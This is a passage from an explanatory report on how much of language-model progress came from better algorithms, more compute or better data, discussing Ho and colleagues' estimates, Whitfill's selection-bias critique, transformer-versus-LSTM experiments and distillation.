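Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the formula. In some, methods improve the use of both parameters and data, and in others they improve the use of only one. Some versions have separate constants for each test set, and in a few the exponents can change over time or differ between transformers and other designs. They fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, which made 90 combinations.

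They compared the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to every model except one, predicting the loss of the model left out, and repeating this for each model. A formula with too many adjustable constants can match the data it was fitted to, but it tends to predict the left-out models poorly.

The version they preferred gives each test set its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version had a slightly lower squared error (0.0485 instead of 0.0486), but it needed two more constants and gave a separate rate for each test set. In versions with varying exponents, the gain from better methods depends on scale. These versions did nearly as well, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation, so the sample isn't enough to tell whether the gain does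 depend on scale.

The central estimate changed when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, at the end of 2024. Ho and colleagues had rechecked their data, corrected errors and changed how they pooled the formulas. They had first pooled the ten best combinations of formula and penalty, which could include the same formula several times, but now pooled different formulas, each with its best penalty.

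| Estimate | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| March 2024, pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| NeurIPS 2024, preferred formula | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 3.9 (1.8 to 32) |
| NeurIPS 2024, pooled | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 3.0 (1.4 to about 10,000) |

The fastest rates in the table aren't believable, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of them too. The slow ends of the ranges are more informative. If the formula is right, they all imply that the compute needed fell at least 1.4-fold a year.

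The estimate also depends on how training data is counted. The main analysis counts the text in the training set once, however many times the model passed over it. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass, the first version of the data gave a halving time of 3.5 months, or 9.1 months if they assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't state the number. In the revised data, the same assumption gave 1.7 months, with an interval so wide that it included no progress. They give these results little weight because some early models passed over their data 100 to 1,000 times, and a model learns less from each repetition.

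As a simpler check, they picked models with about the same loss and fitted a line to their training compute over time. With the revised data, the compute needed halved every 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a 2019 transformer from Nvidia, and every 16.6 months for models that matched ALiBi, a later transformer. Each line was fitted to only a handful of models. Both estimates fall inside the pooled interval, but they suggest that the compute needed fell about 2-fold a year or less, rather than 3-fold.

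### A 22,000-fold saving, mostly extrapolated

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for language modelling fell about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, which is equivalent to halving every 7.5 months for nine years. Later authors often quote this total for 2012 to 2023, but the count starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the sample with known training compute dates from that year.

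Compounding makes the total reduction very sensitive to the rate. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a reduction of about 7,400-fold. The ends of the first published interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, give reductions of about 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

Nobody observed a reduction of this size. Ho and colleagues found no efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They would hardly expect to find one, because early researchers didn't train old designs with enormous amounts of compute. They warn that their results are not compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues later ran experiments to try to explain the total.

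Physical compute grew even more. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has grown about a million-fold since 2014, which combines with the 22,000-fold saving to give a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Physical compute contributes 58% of that rise, measured in orders of magnitude. The million-fold figure is rounded up generously, since doubling every six months, the rate they cite, gives about 260,000-fold growth in nine years. With the lower figure, physical compute would still account for slightly more than half of the rise.

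They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement in perplexity between pairs of models. The table shows the sum of their separate figures for parameters and data.

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
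| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Across all the pairs of models examined, scale explains 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods explain the remaining 5% to 40%. These shares come from a fitted formula, so they would change if its exponents were wrong.

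Better methods account for a smaller share in the later pairs. Spending on compute also accelerated, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that methods improved more slowly. To test whether the pace changed, Ho and colleagues estimated separate rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked slightly faster after each cut-off, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The test was too weak to rule out a modest speed-up or slowdown.

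### What the formula takes for granted

Every model published on the same day gets the same multipliers, e^(pt) and e^(qt). A student's model and a leading company's model are therefore assumed to be equally efficient, and any difference between them that isn't due to size or data counts as random error.

The multipliers also grow smoothly, whereas real improvements often arrive all at once. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues showed developers in 2022 how to divide compute between parameters and data. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues calculated that following this advice instead of the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. The revised factors are 1.25 and 1.6. A smooth curve spreads such a step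 over several years, so the estimate is better suited to a decade than to any single year.

In the same example, the saving was larger for the larger model, which conflicts with the assumption that a year of progress multiplies compute equally at every scale. Other techniques may help small models but not large ones, and older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer when there is little compute. These effects of scale are hard to detect in the sample because most of the old models are small and most of the large ones are recent.

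### Whitfill's objection

The assumption that all laboratories are equally good biases the estimates as well as adding noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after they have seen how well their methods work, for instance in small experiments. The quality of a laboratory's methods is then correlated with the amount of compute and data it uses. Since that quality isn't measured, the fit attributes part of its effect to scale.

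The direction of the error depends on who has the larger budgets:

- Suppose the laboratories with better methods also use more data. Their losses are low for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. Scale then looks more useful than it is, a year of progress looks equivalent to less compute, and the estimated rate is too slow.
- Suppose the laboratories with better methods use less data. Their low losses make data look less useful than it is, and the estimated rate is too fast.

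Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Firms that are good at collecting data may also be good at designing algorithms. But a firm whose algorithms are far ahead can release the best model without a massive dataset, and if it cares only about leading, it has no reason to pay for more data.

His evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high comes from the exponent β. Ho and colleagues got 0.04, but the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, as corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, give about 0.37. Those experiments kept the methods fixed, so selection can't have affected them. Since the rate of progress is the yearly term divided by β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes it about nine times slower.

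"Nine times slower" describes the growth rate, not the annual factor. The halving time would rise from 8.4 months to about 76, and the annual factor would fall from 2.7 to about 1.12. Better methods would then cut the compute needed by only about 10% a year, and almost all the progress in language modelling would have come from scale.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the sample. He set the true growth rate at 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the methods. The fit estimated growth at 16.5% a year when the correlation was +0.5 and 93% a year when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

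He calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument", and the caution is justified because the two exponents don't describe quite the same thing. The 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E, which is about 1.82 in the corrected Hoffmann formula, while the 0.04 applies to a formula with no floor. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula predicts that doubling the training text would lower the loss by about 0.9%. An exponent of 0.04 would lower it by up to 2.7%, so at that scale the exponent isn't obviously too small. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion training tokens, which is more typical of the sample, the corrected formula predicts a drop of 7%, and there 0.04 does look too small.

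Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch. They attributed it mainly to the range of their data, since about 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range the competing scaling laws have similar slopes, so their exponents are hard to distinguish with these data. They doubted that the missing floor caused the mismatch, because the exponents barely changed when they added one. But the fitted floor was close to zero, which suggests that it couldn't be estimated from the sample.

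Selection alone probably can't explain the whole gap either. Because datasets were growing, a fit that underestimates the effect of data overestimates the effect of time. In Whitfill's simplified equations, the overestimate is the error in β, here 0.33, times the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. If the datasets in the sample grew by more than about 12% a year, subtracting this from the measured yearly term of 0.036 leaves a negative number, which would implausibly mean that methods were getting worse. Either the datasets grew very slowly or something besides selection lowered the estimate of β.

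Despite these doubts about the size of the effect, Whitfill's general point applies to almost any estimate that uses models whose developers chose their own compute budgets. To avoid the problem, he suggests that researchers either run experiments that assign methods and compute independently or look for an event that changed laboratories' compute budgets without changing the quality of their methods.

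### The reply and the wider interval

Anson Ho, a lead author of the original work, accepted the criticism in an essay for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold a year, partly because different approaches give similar rates. That agreement is weaker evidence because most of those approaches also rely on models whose developers chose their own budgets.

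Whitfill had also found an error in the code. According to Ho, it didn't change the numbers very much.

The essay lists the estimate as 3-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. This wider interval predates Whitfill's note, so it was not a response to it. It matches the halving times of about 22 and 2 months that Ho and colleagues gave in their 2024 NeurIPS abstract. Ho attributes the widening to updated data, and the NeurIPS version also mentions the new way of pooling formulas. The central estimate stayed at roughly 3-fold.

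The interval's stated confidence level may also be too high, because Epoch AI gives it as 95% but the NeurIPS abstract gives it as 90%. The 95% interval for the pooled estimate is wider, at 0.9 to 24.6 months.

More importantly, the interval reflects noise in the sample and disagreement among the formulas. It doesn't include the error Whitfill described, because all the formulas treat laboratories as equally good at a given date. His first-pass rate of about 1.12-fold a year is below the interval's lower end.

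### Why perplexity on old tests is a limited measure

A year of better methods lowers perplexity by only about 10% in the original fit. Several changes that have little to do with better training methods can shift it by as much or more. Ho and colleagues list four:

- Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%.
- Undoing some artificial spacing and punctuation in the WikiText-103 test text lowered perplexity by about 10%.
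- Testing a model on text in larger steps, which is cheaper, can raise perplexity by about 10%.
- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed amount of training data cut the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

The last change is a 32% drop, equivalent to nearly four years of progress at 10% a year. Part of the drop may reflect generally better data, but the test consists of Wikipedia articles, so some of the gain probably wouldn't carry over to other text. Ho and colleagues argue that such effects are mostly noise or one-time shifts and can't explain a 10% improvement every year. That is reasonable for the trend as a whole, but a one-time shift worth several years could distort an eleven-year series.

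About 85% of the models had trained on the training portion of the relevant benchmark, and about 13% had also trained on the test portion. Using only the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months from the full revised sample, so training on the benchmark doesn't seem to explain the result.

Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text a model can see. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% of the drop from all algorithmic progress. They didn't control for context length, so their fitted rate may include some of this gain. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can use a fact from hundreds of pages earlier.

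The larger limitation is that the estimate measures how well models predict text such as Wikipedia articles, whereas people now mainly ask them to write programs, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks. Developers train models further for these purposes after the main training run, but Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded such post-training enhancements, including instructions that make a model reason in steps. These enhancements can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of encyclopaedia text, and the estimate would not count that improvement.

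## How much of the gain came from the transformer, and is there one number for it?

Estimates of how much the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced training compute range from a factor of 7 to more than 1,000. They differ partly because researchers compared different tasks and different older systems. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, in which case no single number can describe it.

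### Two ways of reading text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier ones in a fixed-size memory. At each step, learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaces the running summary with attention. For each token, the network calculates how relevant every earlier token is and combines their information, weighted by relevance. It can therefore use a word near the beginning of a passage directly when processing one near the end. However, the computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of the passage's length.

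During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. This makes transformers much faster to train on chips that do many calculations in parallel. But it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so estimates in FLOP don't include this advantage.

### From 7-fold to 61-fold

The best-known figure comes from translation. Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it matched Seq2Seq's English-to-French translations about 20% of the way through training. The gain is therefore

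4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

Three years of research separate the two systems, and attention wasn't the only thing that changed. Hernandez and Brown also compared the larger transformer with GNMT, an LSTM-based system Google released about a year earlier. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The transformer matched its performance after 68% of a 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP training run, a gain of only 9-fold, although GNMT was also a harder target.

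Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the gain at 20- to 50-fold, using training compute figures from the original transformer paper. The lower figure compares the smaller transformer with an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about 23 times as much. The upper figure compares the larger transformer with an ensemble that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 52 times as much. An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained networks, so it takes several times as much compute to train as a single network. The networks in this ensemble were also convolutional, a design better known from image recognition, so the 50-fold figure is weak evidence of the gain from replacing LSTMs.

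Ho and colleagues estimated the gain for language modelling from their sample of published models. They added a constant to their formula to scale the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The fit implied that transformers had about 4.6% lower loss than other designs of the same size, training data and date. Loss falls so slowly with compute that this difference amounts to a 7.2-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) and a 6.6-fold gain at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues quote the estimate as 60-fold, but Ho and colleagues mention a figure of that size only when they cite the translation result.

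The 7-fold estimate barely changes with scale because the formula assumes that LSTMs and transformers benefit equally from more parameters and more data. If the transformer's advantage grew as budgets grew, that growth could appear in the fit as progress over time instead of as part of the transformer's gain. Ho and colleagues also note that tests with longer passages may favour transformers.

### Most later changes are worth less than a factor of two

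Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They first ran ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. For each variant, they tried several learning rates and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

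| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the step that rescales signals | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, which adjusts the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied to signals within the network | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Method of rescaling signals | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
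| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

The optimizer figure depends heavily on the settings. SGD performed very badly when each update used more than 128 examples. The gap shrank to 1.67 only with smaller batches and unusually high momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style transformer by reverting the activation function, the rescaling, the position encoding and the schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains suggests the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. This gap accounts for nearly all of the difference between the 7.9-fold gain they measured over the LSTM and the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplication. Dividing out the four changes leaves a measured gain of 5.9-fold and a predicted gain of 6.1-fold.

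They suggest an analogy with cars, in which a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An old component in a new network may do unusually badly for the same reason, so ablating components one at a time would overstate what each contributed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

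Sanderson and colleagues found that the gains came close to multiplying. They trained a network based on GPT-2 at two sizes and measured how much sooner each variant reached the loss of a plain baseline. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while fully training the larger model would take about 600,000.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
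| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of these three gains | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, as measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The FlashAttention result gives a rough idea of the measurement error. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to use a chip's memory better and should not change what the network learns. Its true gain should therefore be 1, so the measured gain of 1.06 suggests an error of several percent. It did shorten training time, by about a fifth for the smaller model and a third for the larger.

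Sanderson and colleagues classify innovations as compute-independent if they help about equally at every scale, and as compute-dependent if their main benefits appear only with more compute. They put rotary encoding and layer normalisation in the first group and the transformer, multi-query attention and sparse attention in the second. (Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.)

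The paper's experiments support this classification only weakly. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The two compute-dependent changes did better in the larger model, but neither beat the baseline by this measure. Even that is unclear, because both reached a lower loss than the larger baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should have been at least 1.

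Gains also tend to look larger in the papers that introduce an innovation than in later comparisons or in Gundlach and colleagues' own tests. Estimates for mixture of experts differ especially widely. This design divides part of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 7- to 11-fold. The 7 is a speed-up that the developers of one such network reported. The 11 is the ratio of chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, two models that also differ in many other ways and were trained on different chips. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several comparisons and settled on a gain of at most 2-fold.

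### Why a steeper curve gives a growing gain

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gains measured in their ablations and the published gains from other innovations together account for a saving of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. But they had run the ablations on tiny models, so they next tested whether the gains grow with scale.

They trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes on C4, a collection of web text. For each design they picked out the models with the lowest loss for their compute and fitted a curve. All three curves level off at an estimated minimum loss of 1.9:

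LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Early-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The transformers have larger exponents, so their loss falls faster as compute increases. The gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer widened from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower target loss.

The formulas show why. Suppose an early-style transformer trains with compute C, and an LSTM needs compute X to reach the same loss. The minimum loss cancels out, which leaves

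39.7/X^0.067 = 74.9/C^0.089

Solving for X gives

X = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067) ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^1.33

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

X/C ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.33

If the old method has scaling exponent m and the new one has n, the gain is proportional to C^(n/m − 1), where C is compute. With the exponents here, the gain roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

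| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 12,000 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fitted curves show a 29-fold gap only when the LSTM is trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 29-fold figure also seems to involve some extrapolation.

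The early-style and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as equally useful at every scale. They found the same for the optimizer. But if the small difference between the two transformers' exponents (0.089 and 0.093) is real, the gain from the later improvements would grow by a factor of about 1.9 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

### Did the LSTM get a fair test?

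The exponents could be misleading if the researchers tuned one design better than the other. Gundlach and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing eight learning rates for each design at each of 11 sizes. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

Earlier LSTM developers relied on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because they had little text and their models tended to memorise it. In one check, turning dropout off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer at a loss of 5.3. The final comparison left dropout off, but another overlooked setting could have a similar effect, especially if it mattered more at larger sizes.

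Other choices in the experiment may have biased the comparison in either direction. Following earlier practice, Gundlach and colleagues let the LSTM learn from only 32 tokens at a time, which may have held it back. Both designs worked with passages of just 128 tokens, which may have hidden some of the transformer's advantage on long texts. The researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it scales. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs well, whereas the field took years to learn this for transformers.

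Other evidence on the exponents is mixed. The transformer exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by an independent study, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to much larger models and different text, implies about 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, but also Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference in how several designs, including a mix of LSTM and transformer, benefit from more data.

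### From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's

Dividing compute better between parameters and data is another innovation whose value depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each.

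Developers seem to have followed the earlier advice. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM about 1.4, while Chinchilla used 20. Later studies attributed the error in that advice to testing on small models, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and starting every run with a warm-up period of the same length.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by the new advice without training any models. They put the numbers of parameters and tokens that Kaplan and colleagues recommend into the Hoffmann formula to predict the loss, then found the least compute that could reach that loss with the best division between parameters and tokens. They used the formula's original constants, not the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues. The table gives the result with each set.

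| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the Kaplan rule | Tokens under the Kaplan rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18 | 7.8 |

Kaplan and colleagues' rule is close to optimal at the scales where they ran their experiments, so replacing it saves almost nothing when training small models. At larger scales, the rule leaves models increasingly short of data. The saving therefore grows with compute here too, but it comes from correcting a bad extrapolation.

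The corrected constants noticeably reduce the estimated saving, and the revised estimates from Ho and colleagues are lower still. It is well established that the transformer improved efficiency, but not by how much.

### Does it add up to 22,000?

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM, made up of three factors:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early-style transformer that follows the Kaplan rule
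- 3.7-fold from switching to Chinchilla's division between parameters and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, which is roughly 1.33 for the later transformer components multiplied by 2 for mixture of experts

An earlier version of their paper gave a larger total, 6,930-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the current total and the new division for about 16%.

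The 352-fold gain is for a transformer trained with a poor split of compute between model size and data. The experiments compared the LSTM with early-style transformers that had plenty of data, and extrapolating that gap to 10²² FLOP gives about 1,300-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then divided this by the calculated gain from a better split of compute to get 352. With the corrected constants, the gain from the better split would have been about 2.3-fold and the gain from the transformer about 570-fold, but the total would not have changed.

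The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could make up the difference. Their experiments make it plausible that a field with few large inventions could appear to make enormous progress because one invention became more valuable as compute budgets grew.

However, the rough agreement between the two totals only weakly supports that answer. The 22,000 is an extrapolation with a very wide margin of error, and the 3,360 depends on the amount of compute chosen to represent 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used about 10²² FLOP, based on a trend across notable models, whereas Ho and colleagues took 10²⁵ FLOP as typical of leading models in early 2024. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same curves would give a total of roughly 32,000.

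The exponents matter just as much. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, a change of about 0.006, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That test held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. Without this restriction, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although some of those curves would no longer fit the experiments. Changing the assumed minimum loss had little effect by comparison.

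Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude, and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The LSTM curve could bend in either direction beyond about 10¹⁷ FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues' own LSTM runs stop. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute over the range they cover, but the figure of 352 does little more than illustrate what would follow if that growth continued.

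### The same models improve by 63% a year or not at all

Gundlach and colleagues draw another conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact exponents. It concerns how fast algorithms improve for a developer who trains a modern transformer with mixture of experts every year, using more compute each time but never changing the design.

The gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. The formula above gives nearly the same rate. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models, the gain grows by a factor of 4.2^0.33, or about 1.6. The gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2-fold, so its growth rate is zero. Against early-style transformers that follow the Kaplan rule, the growth rate changes as the models get larger.

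All of these answers are correct. Matching each successive year's model with an LSTM would take a larger multiple of that model's compute, but nobody would have trained that LSTM. The choice of reference algorithm therefore matters whenever the curves aren't parallel. Gundlach and colleagues stress that this measurement problem is separate from the possibility that researchers run out of ideas. Someone could keep measuring rapid progress against a fixed old method even if current methods didn't change.

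The choice of scale matters for the same reason. Very small models gained 7.9-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.2-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 44 months. The extrapolated gain of 3,360-fold over the same period is about 2.1-fold a year. If the larger figure is even roughly right, developers with large budgets received most of the benefit, and a good part of the gain that earlier estimates attributed to the passage of time came from spending more on compute.

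Scale dependence can't explain improvements made without more compute. Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data the more likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data.

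## Did better algorithms or better data bring the savings?

In small models, better training data seems to have saved more compute than better model designs and training methods. The most direct experiment, from September 2026, found a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency from data over six years and a 3.7-fold gain from all the model-side changes combined. But its largest training runs used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla's, and the balance may well be different in large models.

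### What counts as algorithmic

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are residuals. Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract the part due to extra compute, and call the rest algorithmic. The rest therefore includes gains from better training data, which developers get by filtering out spam and duplicates, generating synthetic data by having a model write or rewrite text, and distilling strong models into smaller ones. For this reason, Epoch AI considers "algorithmic progress" a misnomer and prefers "software progress".

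The choice of test affects how much of this work an estimate captures. Better training text may greatly improve a model's exam answers but only slightly improve its predictions of Wikipedia articles. In the comments on his essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that estimates based on perplexity, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, therefore leave out most data improvements. That may be too strong, because Ho and colleagues give the example of a better mix of training text that cut perplexity on WikiText by a third.

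The boundary between data and algorithms is also partly a matter of convention. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from games it played against itself. Those games are training data, but they exist only because of a better algorithm. Another reader noted that a program selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web text.

### DistilBERT and its missing teacher

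How training compute is counted matters most for distillation. DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, learned by imitating BERT's outputs. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving by the usual count, which covers only the final training run. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

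Developers can spread the teacher's compute over several students. If each student uses a fraction s of the teacher's compute and k students share the same teacher, the gain per student is 1/(s + 1/k).

| How the teacher's training is counted | Compute per student, relative to BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3% | 33 |
| In full, for one student | 103% | 0.97 |
| Shared among 10 students | 13% | 7.7 |
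| Shared among 100 students | 4% | 25 |

Even these figures overstate the gain from distillation. A compute-equivalent gain should compare models with equal performance, and the last 3% of BERT's performance may have taken a large part of its training. The teacher also has to process the text that the student learns from. The teacher uses two operations per parameter per token, and a student 60% as large uses six, so running the teacher adds roughly half to the compute needed to train the student.

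A company that wants to match a model it can already query can reasonably leave out the cost of training that teacher model, because someone else paid for it. But leaving out the teacher's training is misleading in an estimate of how efficiently the field creates new abilities. Synthetic data raises the same problem when a larger model generates it. Leading models may be affected too, since Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

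A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that distillation can bring only a one-time saving, because once every company distils its small models, they should improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling, because a better large model can be distilled into a better small model of the same size, so an ever smaller model can reach a fixed level of ability. The saving can therefore continue for years, but only if someone keeps training better large models.

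### Millidge's argument

AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI calls his argument the best it knows of for this position. One of his examples compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Millidge considers their designs and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks in the tests.

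He compares the newer model to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. He suggests that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure old forum posts, but that nobody tests for that. If he is right, part of the gain comes from choosing what the model learns, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on popular benchmarks would overstate the improvement in everything else.

Millidge also points to spending on data. Surge AI, which pays people to produce and label training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. This spending shows that developers value data highly, but it doesn't measure how much training compute the data saves. Much of the money goes to training after the main run, which most of the estimates so far exclude.

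Epoch AI finds the argument plausible because model designs have changed so little. Its best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But Epoch AI isn't sure that data makes up the difference, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

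Millidge gave no estimate of the share due to data and said he could be wrong. He proposed testing this by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute for every run.

### A guess based on nanochat

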